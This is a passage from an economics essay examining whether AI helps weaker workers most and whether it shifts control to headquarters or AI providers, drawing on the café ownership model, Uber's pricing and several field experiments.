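| Kept if the provider takes all the gain | 50 | 100 | 2.0 | 90 |

The provider takes 45 of the 240 units. Both workers are better off and more equal than before. But the provider can withdraw the AI and return both to their original output. With no competitors, it could also charge them almost the whole gain. They would then produce similar amounts but keep little more than 50 and 100.

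The weaker worker also depends more on the AI. If the provider charges half of each worker's gain, the weaker worker keeps 80 units and would lose 30 of them without the AI, while the stronger worker keeps 115 and would lose 15. In Emerson's terms, the provider therefore has more power over the weaker worker, whom it helped more. If a second provider offered an equally good model, neither worker would lose much by leaving the first and the price would fall, but their outputs would be as equal as before.

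The Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh thinks a shortage of alternatives is likely. In *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (2026), he points out that factories bought their own electrical machinery and offices bought their own computers, but many businesses now get AI as a service from a few outside companies. He warns that these companies could become "toll roads" for the whole economy.

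### A common cause

Some economists go further and argue that the same process makes workers more equal and concentrates control. Much of a skilled worker's advantage is tacit knowledge. Once software contains that knowledge, less skilled colleagues can use it and catch up, as when an AI customer-support assistant learned from the replies of a company's best agents. But the employer then needs the skilled worker less, and whoever owns the software decides who may use it.

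Amazon's warehouses are an example from before generative AI. Autor and Thompson note that Amazon helped pioneer the systems that took over the harder part of inventory clerks' work, and they quote an undercover worker who said in 2013 that "we don't think for ourselves". More people could do the job because the company's software made more of the decisions. This effect may not last, because Amazon now plans to replace many warehouse workers with robots. The remaining jobs could be fewer, more technical and better paid.

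*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) formally models this claim about knowledge and control. Erik Brynjolfsson is an economist at Stanford. Zoë Hitzig is at Harvard, and the slides the two presented in September 2025 also list her as affiliated with OpenAI.

### Hayek's argument about knowledge

The model starts from a 1945 essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek. In the 1930s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy well by setting prices and production targets. Hayek replied that no board could have enough, because much of the relevant knowledge belongs to people on the spot. A haulier knows which lorry will come back half empty, and a shopkeeper knows what spare stock could cover a shortage. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, and much of it is hard to put into words. Hayek concluded that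 the people who have it should make the decisions, because they can't pass it on to a central decision-maker.

The same reasoning applies inside a company. A café chain's headquarters could decide what each café bakes, but the local manager knows what the neighbours like to eat. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask what happens when AI can collect that knowledge and send it to headquarters.

### Who should own the cafés

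The model has two café managers and a headquarters. Either each manager owns a café or headquarters owns both. All three then decide how much effort to put into the business, for example into learning local tastes. No contract can specify this effort in advance, so how much each puts in depends on the share of the proceeds they expect. A manager who owns the café can expect a larger share, because they could carry on alone if talks with headquarters failed.

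The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory. Each of the three parties receives the amount its arrival adds to the proceeds, averaged over all the orders in which they could join the business. The managers can't coordinate with each other directly, so a manager who arrives before headquarters works alone.

Two numbers then decide who should own the cafés:

- λ (lambda) measures the benefit of coordination. If λ is 1.5, a manager's effort is worth half as much again when headquarters directs both cafés together, for instance by moving stock between them. If λ is 1, coordination adds nothing.
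- α (alpha) measures how well a manager can do alone. If α is 0.2, a manager who owns the café but works without headquarters gets 20 per cent of the value that the same effort would produce with headquarters' help.

Suppose an extra hour of effort adds £60 when a manager and headquarters run one café together. If α is 0.2, the same hour adds £12 when the manager runs the café alone.

| When the manager joins | Chance | Hour adds, if managers own the cafés | Hour adds, if headquarters owns both |
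|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 1/3 | Same in both cases | Same in both cases |
| Second, just after headquarters | 1/6 | £60 | £60 × λ |
| Before headquarters | 1/2 | £12 | £0 |

We can ignore the row that is the same in both cases. From the other two, a manager who owns the café expects 60/6 + 12/2 = £16 for the extra hour. A manager whose café belongs to headquarters expects £10 × λ. The manager therefore has more reason to work hard under central ownership if λ is greater than 1.6. For any α, the condition is

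λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés. Each party gets only part of the benefit of their own effort, so they all tend to invest too little, and stronger incentives raise the total value. If λ > 1 + 3α, the business as a whole does better when headquarters owns everything (Proposition 1). When managers can do nothing alone (α = 0), any benefit from coordination meets this condition. When they can do just as well alone (α = 1), the condition requires λ above 4. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because central ownership can also be better at a lower λ if headquarters' investment matters much more than the managers'.

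### When knowledge can move

Proposition 2 adds Hayek's point. Suppose a café is useless without knowledge of its neighbourhood, which only its manager can have. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, when only one manager has joined, the other café adds nothing and there is nothing to coordinate, so £60 × λ in the table falls to £60. The manager now expects £10 for the extra hour if headquarters owns the café, but still expects £16 if the manager owns it. Headquarters' incentives are the same either way. The managers should therefore own the cafés, however large λ is.

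AI can undo this result by turning local knowledge into something headquarters can own. It can make old paper records searchable, learn know-how from recordings of people at work, and find unnoticed patterns. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that Walmart's head office can now learn from sales data what only a shopkeeper once knew, such as which customers are loyal to peppermint ice cream. When headquarters owns both the café and the knowledge that makes it useful, Proposition 1 applies again. With λ at 2 and α at 0.2, the manager's reward for the extra hour under central ownership rises from £10 to £20, more than the £16 an owner would expect.

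AI also lets headquarters keep track of more cafés. If a chain has N cafés but headquarters can handle information from only K of them, central ownership does better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, λ must exceed about 2.4 if headquarters can handle 50 cafés, but only about 1.2 if it can handle all 100.

These results concern the business's total output, and a manager can lose power even when that total rises. The manager who owned the café could earn £12 from the extra hour without headquarters, but after the change earns nothing without it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore expect people's bargaining power to fall as control moves to the centre.

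The model assumes that all managers are equally able, so it does not itself predict that they will become more equal. That prediction requires a further assumption, that headquarters learns what its best manager does and tells the others to do the same. Their results would then converge, and each manager would be easier to replace.

### Predictions and early evidence

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They add that economic control can turn into political power, because large firms can lobby more effectively and because AI companies increasingly shape what people read when they search for information.

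Their clearest example of lost freedom is Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain. In the 1980s, its headquarters used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in more staff and hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan," said its co-founder, Debbi Fields. Walmart connected its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff decided what each shop would stock.

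American retail has also become more concentrated. The four largest firms had less than 15 per cent of the market in the 1970s and have over 40 per cent today. Independent single shops accounted for about half of retail sales and jobs in 1977 and a third in 2007. Other research finds that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger, mostly in sales rather than staff.

Nearly all of this happened before generative AI, so it supports the general mechanism more than the forecast about AI. The growth of chains is also indirect evidence, because chains had other reasons to grow, such as cheaper bulk buying, and a firm's market share doesn't show who makes the decisions in its shops. Mrs. Fields and Walmart do show decisions moving to headquarters, but they are two famous successes, not a representative sample. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave it to future research to test whether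 firms that adopt AI centralise more than others.

### Why control might spread out instead

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that favour local control. Some knowledge is hard to record, such as what a good nurse reads in a patient's face. AI systems learn less about rare situations because they have few examples. Some decisions can't wait for a distant computer. A rover on Mars, for example, has to act before instructions could arrive from Earth. The law may require a licensed pilot or physician, and people may want a human judge.

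They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, although local control may still do better in turbulent times. That prediction is more convincing for the technical limits than for the legal ones, because a more capable AI can learn from fewer examples but would still be subject to licensing laws.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply to the model, the economist Avi Goldfarb questions which way knowledge will move, since headquarters has tacit knowledge too. In many franchises, the manual already spells out the local manager's decisions, while the hard-won expertise in marketing and supply chains is at headquarters. AI could give that expertise to the owner of a single restaurant, who could then forecast demand and plan stock as well as a chain does. *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs* (2025) similarly predicts that chatbots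 will flatten any advantage that comes purely from knowing more, as a head office's advantage over a small competitor often does.

In the café model, Goldfarb's restaurant owner has a higher α. If AI raises α from 0.2 to 0.6, the condition for central ownership requires λ to exceed 2.8 instead of 1.6. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could move outwards, but they think headquarters will keep its advantage wherever coordination matters a lot. The disagreement is about whether AI changes λ or α more. No study has yet measured both before and after a firm adopts AI.

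Goldfarb also points out that coordination doesn't always require central decisions. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, handles payments and logistics for many sellers who still run their own businesses. Both sides cite Sam Altman's prediction of a one-person company worth a billion dollars. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present it as a sign of concentration, since one person would control so much. Goldfarb replies that it could equally mean that individuals can compete with large corporations.

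People can have knowledge without the authority to act on it. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a paper on workplace design, argues that AI flattens a hierarchy only if the firm also lets employees make decisions. A café manager who receives an excellent sales forecast gains little power if a supervisor still places the orders.

### From headquarters to AI providers

The model explains why a café chain might take control from its managers, but it doesn't show that the company whose AI the chain uses will take control from the chain.

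In the model, headquarters owns the cafés and the knowledge needed to run them. An AI provider usually owns neither and, depending on the contract, may not receive the chain's data. Headquarters also gains from running the two cafés together, whereas a provider that serves a bakery and a law firm has little to coordinate between them. There is only one headquarters, so the managers can't take their cafés to a better one, but a chain can change its AI provider if another sells a comparable AI model. Goldfarb expects competing providers and open-weight models to limit the power of AI companies for this reason.

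The argument can extend to providers if we assume that a chain builds its whole operation around one provider's model, that the model accumulates knowledge of the business that the chain cannot take elsewhere, and that no rival model is nearly as good. The chain is then in much the same position as a manager who has lost both the café and the knowledge. A provider could also use what it learned from its customers to start its own cafés. Each assumption is plausible in some markets, but each needs its own evidence, and none follows from the fact that AI helps novices more than experts.

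### Taxi drivers

Taxi driving is a useful example because software took over some of a driver's skill more than a decade ago. London's black-cab drivers must pass an exam called the Knowledge, which Quartz's *A London taxi driver needs to memorize 25,000 streets* traces to complaints about cab drivers after the Great Exhibition of 1851. Satellite navigation gave anyone with a phone much of the same ability. Autor's lecture slides *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise* (2024) use the Waze app and London's taxi drivers to illustrate how technology can leave valuable expertise "stranded".

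The best measurement of levelling among drivers comes from a related tool, an app called AI Navi that predicted where passengers would be and suggested a route past them. Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, studied 520 taxi drivers in Yokohama, Japan, in December 2019. Drivers spend more than half their working time looking for passengers.

The drivers chose when to switch the app on, and they tended to do so when passengers were scarce, so searches with the app took longer on average (15.6 minutes, compared with 11.7 without it). To account for this, Kanazawa and colleagues compared each driver's searches with and without the app, controlling for district, date and hour. As a further check, they used the fact that passengers' destinations sometimes leave drivers in unfamiliar places, where they are more likely to use the app.

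They found that the app cut search time by about 5 per cent overall. Drivers who had been slow to find passengers in the previous two months saved about 7 per cent, while the best drivers saved no measurable time. The gap between the two groups shrank by about 14 per cent. During the month-long trial, 61 per cent of drivers never tried the app. In the University of Tokyo's *AI narrows the productivity gap* (2025), Yasutora Watanabe, one of the economists who ran the study, calls AI a "deskilling" technology because it reduces the advantage of skilled drivers.

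Japan did not allow ride-hailing services such as Uber at the time. The Yokohama drivers found their own passengers and worked for ordinary taxi firms, which paid them a fixed percentage of their fares. The app made the drivers more equal without giving anyone new control over their fares or their customers.

Elsewhere, ride-hailing companies did take control. *Uber Drivers of Disruption* explains that Uber owns no cars but matches passengers with self-employed drivers and keeps part of each fare. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, headquarters gains control by owning the physical assets, whereas Uber controlled drivers' access to passengers.

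Many more people then became drivers. *Expertise*, a set of lecture slides by Autor and Thompson (2026), reports that the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States was 40 per cent above its 1980 level in 2000 and 249 per cent above it in 2018. Their pay fell slightly relative to other workers'. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen compared American cities that Uber entered at different times (Oxford Martin School, 2017). The number of self-employed drivers rose by almost 50 per cent after Uber arrived, and the wages of salaried drivers fell by about 10 per cent compared with cities that Uber had not yet entered. Drivers in both groups of cities could use satellite navigation, so the fall in wages must come largely from Uber's arrival.

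### What control allowed Uber to do

Uber's control over its drivers became clearer when it changed how it set their pay. In Britain it used to keep a fixed share of every fare, first 20 per cent and later 25. In 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, in which an algorithm sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers could no longer see what the passenger had paid, and Uber banned them from asking.

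*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examined the change using data on 1.5 million trips, which 258 British drivers had obtained from Uber under data protection law. Uber's average share of fares stayed at 25 per cent, but its median share rose to 29 per cent and it kept more than half of some fares. Drivers' average pay, adjusted for inflation and counting time spent waiting for work, fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after.

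The change also made drivers less equal. Binns and colleagues could follow 114 of them through both years. Hourly pay fell for 93 and rose for 21, although the two groups had earned similar amounts before. The drivers whose pay rose had not worked noticeably different hours or been driving for longer. An earlier study of 1.4 million rides in Austin, Texas, *Evaluation of Ride-Sourcing Search Frictions and Driver Productivity* (2018), also found that drivers' earnings depended on which trips the company sent them, and that higher prices at busy times widened the differences. Drivers who navigate equally well can still earn very different amounts when a platform assigns the work.

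Some of what experienced drivers knew about the job also went out of date. To test this, Binns and colleagues trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in the next. A model trained on 2021 trips explained about 84 per cent of the variation in pay in 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay worse than guessing the average every time. A model trained on 2023 trips worked well again for 2024, so drivers could perhaps learn the new pattern, at least until Uber changed it again.

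The drivers in this study volunteered through a group that campaigns for gig workers, so they may have had more complaints than most. Demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed in the same period, and Binns and colleagues do not claim that dynamic pricing caused the whole fall in pay. But Uber could clearly change the terms on its own. One driver said the drivers had all agreed to the new system "because we do not have any other option".

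### Whether navigation gave platforms their power

Navigation software probably helped ride-hailing companies grow. An article in Newsweek argues that without GPS, no car service could have competed with London cabbies, who know their routes from memory. A company that needs thousands of new drivers can't wait for each one to memorise the city's streets.

But navigation alone was not enough to give platforms control. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising Autor and Thompson's account, notes that ride-hailing also in effect deregulated an industry in which cities had limited the number of taxis and required drivers to hold a special licence. The companies also needed phones that could report where everyone was, and enough drivers and passengers to attract more of each. In Yokohama, where the law kept ride-hailing out, software narrowed the gap between drivers and no platform took over. No study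 has separated the effect of navigation from these other changes, so we can say only that it made platform control easier.

Navigation apps made drivers more equal, but Uber gained power over them. Google owns both Waze and Google Maps, and neither app decides which passenger a driver picks up or what the trip pays. A driver who dislikes one can open the other. Uber's power comes from controlling access to passengers and the price of each trip, and a driver who leaves loses those passengers and the income from them.

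An AI provider that only advises a café owner on what to bake is like Waze. It would be more like Uber if its agents also chose cafés for millions of customers, because an owner who left would then lose those customers as well as the advice.

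## Do weaker performers gain most? Experiments where AI supplies the answer

Both people who expect AI to spread power and people who expect AI's owners to take control rely on the finding that AI helps weaker performers most. This finding comes mainly from studies of office work in which AI could draft much of the answer.

In 2023, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing tasks to 444 college-educated professionals and let some of them use ChatGPT, then a few months old. Those with ChatGPT wrote better and faster, and people who had written poorly without it improved most. Later studies looked at larger groups, real jobs and people with very different schooling.

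### Copying the best support workers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large company that sells business software. Most were in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. A chat took about 40 minutes, and workers spent much of that time diagnosing the problem. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some workers an assistant built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The assistant suggested replies, which workers could use, edit or ignore.

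The company could train only a few people at a time, so workers on the same team received the assistant in different months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each worker's output after getting the assistant with the change among workers who did not have it yet. This is weaker than a randomised experiment because managers chose who went first. But the company had also run a small pilot with randomly chosen workers, who improved by a similar amount.

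With the assistant, workers resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced improved by about 30 per cent, and the least skilled fifth by 36 per cent. The most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. The gap therefore narrowed in both relative and absolute terms. New workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

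The assistant narrowed the gap by passing on what the best workers did. Its maker trained it on past chats, labelled with how long each took, whether the worker solved the problem and whether the company rated that worker a top performer. For example, top performers often asked more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which saved them from solving the wrong problem. The model could learn such habits without anyone writing them down, and then suggest them to everyone. These suggestions helped weaker workers more because top workers already knew most of them.

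The chats fit this explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored the similarity between strong and weak workers' wording on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.55 to 0.61 with the assistant, mainly because weaker workers changed how they wrote. The assistant also saved the most time on problems that a worker had rarely seen.

Workers kept some of the improvement when the software went down. Those who had used the assistant for a few months handled chats faster during outages than they had before they started using it, but only if they had usually followed its suggestions. Outages were rare, so this estimate is imprecise.

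The best workers also came to follow the suggestions more often, even though the quality of their work slipped. If they stop working out better replies of their own, later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from.

Luck doesn't seem to explain why the weakest workers gained most. A worker who has a bad month will usually do better the next month, with or without AI, so luck alone could make the weakest appear to improve most. But it would also make the best workers appear to get worse, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no fall in the number of issues those workers resolved after the assistant arrived. Luck also can't explain why new workers gained more than veterans, since time in the job doesn't depend on luck.

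### People with more and less schooling

These workers all did the same job. Cruces and colleagues tested whether AI also narrows the gap between people with different levels of education. They recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 through survey companies. The 520 people in the less educated group had finished secondary school, and some had completed less than half of a further course. The 654 in the more educated group had completed more than half of a further course, and most had finished it.

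Each participant read an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to explain what had gone wrong and propose a solution, using a short report that contained everything they needed. About half the participants, chosen at random, could use an assistant that was built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and already had the report. The experiment ran from September to November 2025, about five years after the support workers began to receive GPT-3.

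Another OpenAI model marked the replies, giving two thirds of the marks for content and one third for writing. An AI marker might favour text that AI helped to write, so two economics students marked a tenth of the replies without knowing who had used AI. Their marks closely matched the model's.

The table gives scores in SDs, with the average of less educated people without AI set at zero.

| | Less educated, no AI | Less educated, AI | More educated, no AI | More educated, AI | Gap without AI | Gap with AI |
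|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the task (SD) | 0 | 1.242 | 0.548 | 1.382 | 0.548 | 0.139 |
| Found the main cause (%) | 50 | 84 | 65 | 88 | 15 | 4 |
| Minutes taken | 10.7 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Later questions, answered without AI (SD) | 0 | 0.171 | 0.300 | 0.371 | 0.300 | 0.200 |

AI raised the less educated group's score by 1.242 SD and the more educated group's by 0.834 SD, which closed about three quarters of the gap. The remaining gap of 0.139 SD is small enough to be due to chance. Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it. The gap narrowed in content as well as writing, so AI did more than improve people's prose.

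This result seems to conflict with the British experiment by Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, in which ChatGPT did not narrow the gap between people with more and less education. But Cruces and colleagues point out that the two groups in that experiment did equally well without AI, so there was no gap to narrow.

### What the chat logs showed

The two groups used the assistant about equally. On average, people in each group sent almost three messages and asked for help with about 61 per cent of the task's parts. About two thirds asked it to write the reply for them.

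More educated people gave the assistant more detailed instructions and were more likely to work through the problem in an organised way. They were also more likely to combine its text with their own or reword it. Less educated people were 10 percentage points more likely to paste in its text whole. Cruces and colleagues think these differences help explain why a small gap remained. But the logs aren't proof of this, because people chose how to use the assistant.

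### What remained without the AI

Straight after the task, everyone answered questions about the same business problem without AI. Less educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.171 SD higher than those who had not, so they had learned something. More educated people gained less, and their gain could be due to chance. The gap between more and less educated people was 0.200 SD among those who had just used AI and 0.300 SD among those who had not, a difference that could also be due to chance. AI did much less to narrow this gap in unaided performance than the gap in what people produced with its help, which it nearly closed.

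Among people who got a lot of help from the AI, those who spent little time on the task scored as well on it as those who spent longer, but they retained less. They averaged only 0.07 SD on the later questions, compared with 0.73 SD for the slower group. The slower group may already have been more motivated, although the difference remained after Cruces and colleagues allowed for education, age, gender and work experience. The questions were about a problem people had just read, so they don't test whether anyone gained a lasting skill.

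### Consultants inventing a shoe

Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested a much more select group, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. All of them first did a task without AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4 (as it stood in April 2023), or with GPT-4 and a short guide to using it well.

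About half of the consultants had to complete 18 steps to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. Those with AI completed 12.2 per cent more steps than those without it, and worked 25.1 per cent faster. Human graders gave their answers about 5.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.4 for the group without AI.

Consultants who had done worse on the first task seemed to gain more from AI. With AI, those in the lower half scored about 43 per cent higher on the shoe task than on the first task, and those in the upper half 17 per cent higher. But this comparison leaves out the consultants who never had AI. Some people in the lower half had probably scored below their usual level on the first task and would have improved anyway, so the figures may exaggerate how much AI narrowed the gap.

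AI also did not make the consultants' results more alike overall. The standard deviation of their scores was 0.45 points without AI, 0.52 with GPT-4 and the guide, and 0.61 with GPT-4 alone. If AI helped those who started behind to catch up, it must also have created new differences, perhaps between people who used it well and people who used it badly.

### Consultants misled by AI

The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone simply gave it the instructions and the files. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the correct answer depended on details in interviews with the company's staff.

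Without AI, 84.5 per cent of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6 per cent of those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those with GPT-4 and the guide. Graders who had not been told the right answer found the AI users' recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when the brand was wrong.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the limit of what AI can do a "jagged technological frontier", because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. AI helped the consultants a great deal on tasks inside the frontier, but on a task outside it, many trusted a wrong answer in their own field. This weakens the argument that experts gain from AI because they notice its mistakes. But the researchers designed that one task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the result can't show how often this happens, and a newer model might get the task right.

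### Software developers

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company randomly chose which developers got early access to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a developer types. The experiments used the versions of Copilot available in 2022 and 2023, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, according to InfoQ (2024).

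Developers who used Copilot completed 26 per cent more pull requests a week. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which a colleague usually reviews. Weekly numbers vary a lot, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 per cent.

The evidence of levelling is weaker still, because only Microsoft supplied data on when developers were hired and how senior they were. DX's *Copilot’s impact on productivity*, a summary in a software company's newsletter, reports gains of 27 to 39 per cent for newer developers and 8 to 13 per cent for longer-serving ones, depending on the measure of output. Junior developers gained 21 to 40 per cent and senior ones 7 to 16 per cent. But a new employee is not necessarily a weak programmer, and newer developers were also more likely to use Copilot, which makes it harder to tell whether they got more out of it or just used it more.

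Only 8.5 per cent of the Microsoft developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders raised the figure to 42.5 per cent, and soon afterwards the company let everyone else use it too. Demirer stressed to MIT Sloan that the companies designed and ran the experiments, while the researchers analysed the data. Microsoft employs two of the researchers and owns GitHub, which sells Copilot.

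### Room at the top of the scale

If a test has a maximum score, AI can appear to narrow the gap between weak and strong performers when it hasn't. Suppose a weak performer scores 5 out of 10 without AI, a strong one scores 8, and AI improves the work of both by 4 points. Without the maximum, they would score 9 and 12, but the strong performer can only get 10. The gap seems to shrink from 3 points to 1, although both improved equally.

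This can't explain the result for support workers, because the number of issues they can resolve per hour has no set maximum. Neither does the number of pull requests. The consultants' scores were capped at 10, but the average was below 6, which left plenty of room to improve.

The maximum score is a bigger concern in the Argentine experiment. With AI, 21 per cent of more educated people and 13 per cent of less educated people scored between 9.75 and the maximum of 10, so the limit may have hidden improvement in more of the more educated group. But the gap narrowed by 0.408 SD. To explain all of that, the limit would have had to hide an average of almost 2 SD of improvement among the 21 per cent, even if it hid none in the other group. It probably explains some of the narrowing, but not most of it.

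With AI, the share of people who found the main cause of the problem rose by 35 percentage points among the less educated and 23 among the more educated. But the share who missed it fell by about two thirds in both groups, from 50 to 16 per cent among the less educated and from 35 to 12 per cent among the more educated. On this measure, AI was about equally good at helping people in either group who would have failed without it. The less educated gained more because more of them would have failed.

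### Samples that hiring has narrowed

Another objection is that employers have already selected the people in most of these studies. Boston Consulting Group accepts about 1 per cent of applicants, so even its weaker consultants are very capable. If AI brings them closer to their colleagues, we learn little about whether it would narrow the gap between a consultant and someone the firm would never hire. Selection also makes luck a bigger problem, because the closer people are in ability, the more chance contributes to differences between their scores on one test.

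Cruces and colleagues avoided much of this by recruiting participants outside of firms and grouping them by education, which doesn't change when someone has a bad day. Their result held when they used other education cutoffs.

Still, everyone in their sample had finished secondary school and had access to a personal computer, and about a third of those who qualified did not complete the experiment. People with and without AI dropped out at similar rates, so the dropouts should not distort the comparison between them. But we can't tell from the experiment whether AI would help someone who struggles to read a two-page report or use a computer.

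### What the tasks have in common

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues judge how complex a task is by how much knowledge it needs, how clear its goal is, how much its parts depend on each other, and how much background a person must know. They call a task complex if it is demanding in at least three of these four ways.

The Argentine task was simple by this standard. It needed no specialist knowledge, the boss's email set out the questions, and the report supplied the background. Support workers needed to know the product, but each customer brought a definite problem, and the assistant could draw on past chats and company documents. Inventing a shoe is more open-ended, but the researchers had divided the work into 18 instructions and had checked beforehand that AI gave useful answers to simple requests.

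In these tasks, someone else had defined the problem, and the AI had enough information to draft a good answer. A person could submit the draft with few changes, as many of the Argentines did. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that such gains may come from "passive pasting", in which people hand in the AI's work as their own. The brand task also had a clear question, but the AI's draft was wrong, and consultants who relied on it did worse.

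None of these experiments tested whether people could find a problem worth solving, the skill that Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to make more valuable. Studies of entrepreneurs and experienced programmers, whose work depends more on this skill, have found that stronger performers sometimes gain most. The developers in Cui's experiments came closest to doing such work, because they used Copilot in their ordinary jobs, and those experiments provide the weakest evidence that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger performers.

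## Does levelling survive open-ended work and AI agents?

Shopkeepers have to decide for themselves which problems to work on, and they can't look up the solutions in a report. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI helps with this kind of work in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They gave randomly chosen small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser based on GPT-4, available over WhatsApp, and compared their revenues and profits with those of owners without one.

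*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in *Management Science*, reports the final results. The adviser had no clear effect on average. It made owners whose businesses had been doing badly perform nearly 10 per cent worse, and may have made those whose businesses had been doing well perform over 15 per cent better. The effect on the weaker group was more than 0.20 standard deviations below that on the stronger group. Luck before the experiment can't easily explain this, because weak businesses with the adviser did worse than weak businesses without it.

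Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they chose different parts of it to act on. That choice can matter a lot. Suppose two bakers each sell 100 loaves a day at 50 shillings, and an AI tells both to cut the price to 45, which would raise each baker's sales to 140. The first baker spends 20 shillings on each loaf, so the cut would raise daily profit from 3,000 shillings to 3,500. The second spends 40, so profit would fall from 1,000 to 700. The second baker should ignore the advice, but to see that, the baker has to know what each loaf costs and work out the profit at both prices.

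Ide and Talamàs predicted that AI that only gives advice would help the least knowledgeable people most, but the Kenyan adviser did the opposite. In their model, advice either solves a problem or does nothing, so it can't lead anyone into a worse decision.

### Debating students

*When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) reports an experiment in which 142 students at two Spanish universities debated economic policy one-on-one in spring 2023, on questions such as whether the state should set rents. Nobody could use AI in the first round. A randomly chosen half then had 20 minutes of ChatGPT training and used it to prepare for their remaining debates, while the others could use only ordinary internet sources. Three expert judges who knew nothing about the experiment scored each recording out of 50.

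Students with ChatGPT scored about 2 per cent higher on average, a difference that could be due to chance. But ChatGPT helped students on merit scholarships much more than the rest. The scores below are adjusted for first-round results and other differences between students.

| | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit scholars | 30.2 | 33.75 | 11.8% |
| Other students | 30.5 | 31.0 | 1.5% (could be chance) |

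Without ChatGPT, the two groups scored about the same, so AI opened a gap that had not been there before.

The judges' separate marks suggest why. ChatGPT helped the other students state their position more clearly but didn't make their evidence more credible. The scholars' evidence became much more credible, and they got better at rebutting their opponents. ChatGPT sometimes invented references, so students had to work out which of its claims they could defend in a debate.

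Only about 21 of the 142 students were scholars, and about nine of those had ChatGPT. Roldán-Monés therefore also divided the students by their first-round scores, and again found that the top half gained and the bottom half did not. But the paper gives the top half's gain as 0.47 standard deviations in one place and 0.8 in another. The experiment is a reason to doubt that AI always levels, but it does not reliably show how large the opposite effect is.

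We don't count a 2024 paper that seemed to offer stronger evidence by reporting that AI helped the best materials scientists most. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where its author was a student, disowned the paper in 2025 and said it had no confidence in the data.

### Working outside one's own field

In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI lets people do the work of another occupation. Their experiment, described in Fortune (2026), took place at the British firm IG. The participants were web analysts who regularly write for the company's website, marketing specialists who rarely do, and software developers and data scientists whose work has nothing to do with writing. They all had to outline an article and then write it, some with the company's AI tools and others without.

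With AI, the three groups organised their ideas equally well, according to *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*. The marketing specialists also wrote almost as well as the web analysts, but the technical staff lagged behind by 13 per cent in clarity and competence.

This result shows that levelling has a limit. It does not show that AI widened the gap, which may well have been larger than 13 per cent without AI. The result supports Autor's expectation that AI helps people with some relevant training more than it helps beginners. It fits less well with Agrawal and colleagues' expectation that AI will carry out ideas and leave people to choose them, since here AI made people equal at planning the article but not at writing it. Perhaps anyone can judge whether a short outline makes sense, while a whole article contains many small choices that only an experienced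 writer can assess.

### Who uses AI to program

Daniotti and colleagues' *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used software to detect AI-written code in the public contributions of more than 160,000 developers. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 30 per cent of the functions (small, self-contained pieces of a program) that American developers contributed. Less experienced programmers were more likely to use AI.

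As with Copilot, heavier use doesn't show that beginners gained more. Daniotti and colleagues compared the same developers at times when they used AI more and less, and conservatively estimated that AI had raised American contributions by only 2.4 per cent. Developers who used AI also tried more libraries of ready-made code that were new to them, so some of the benefit may have come from new kinds of work.

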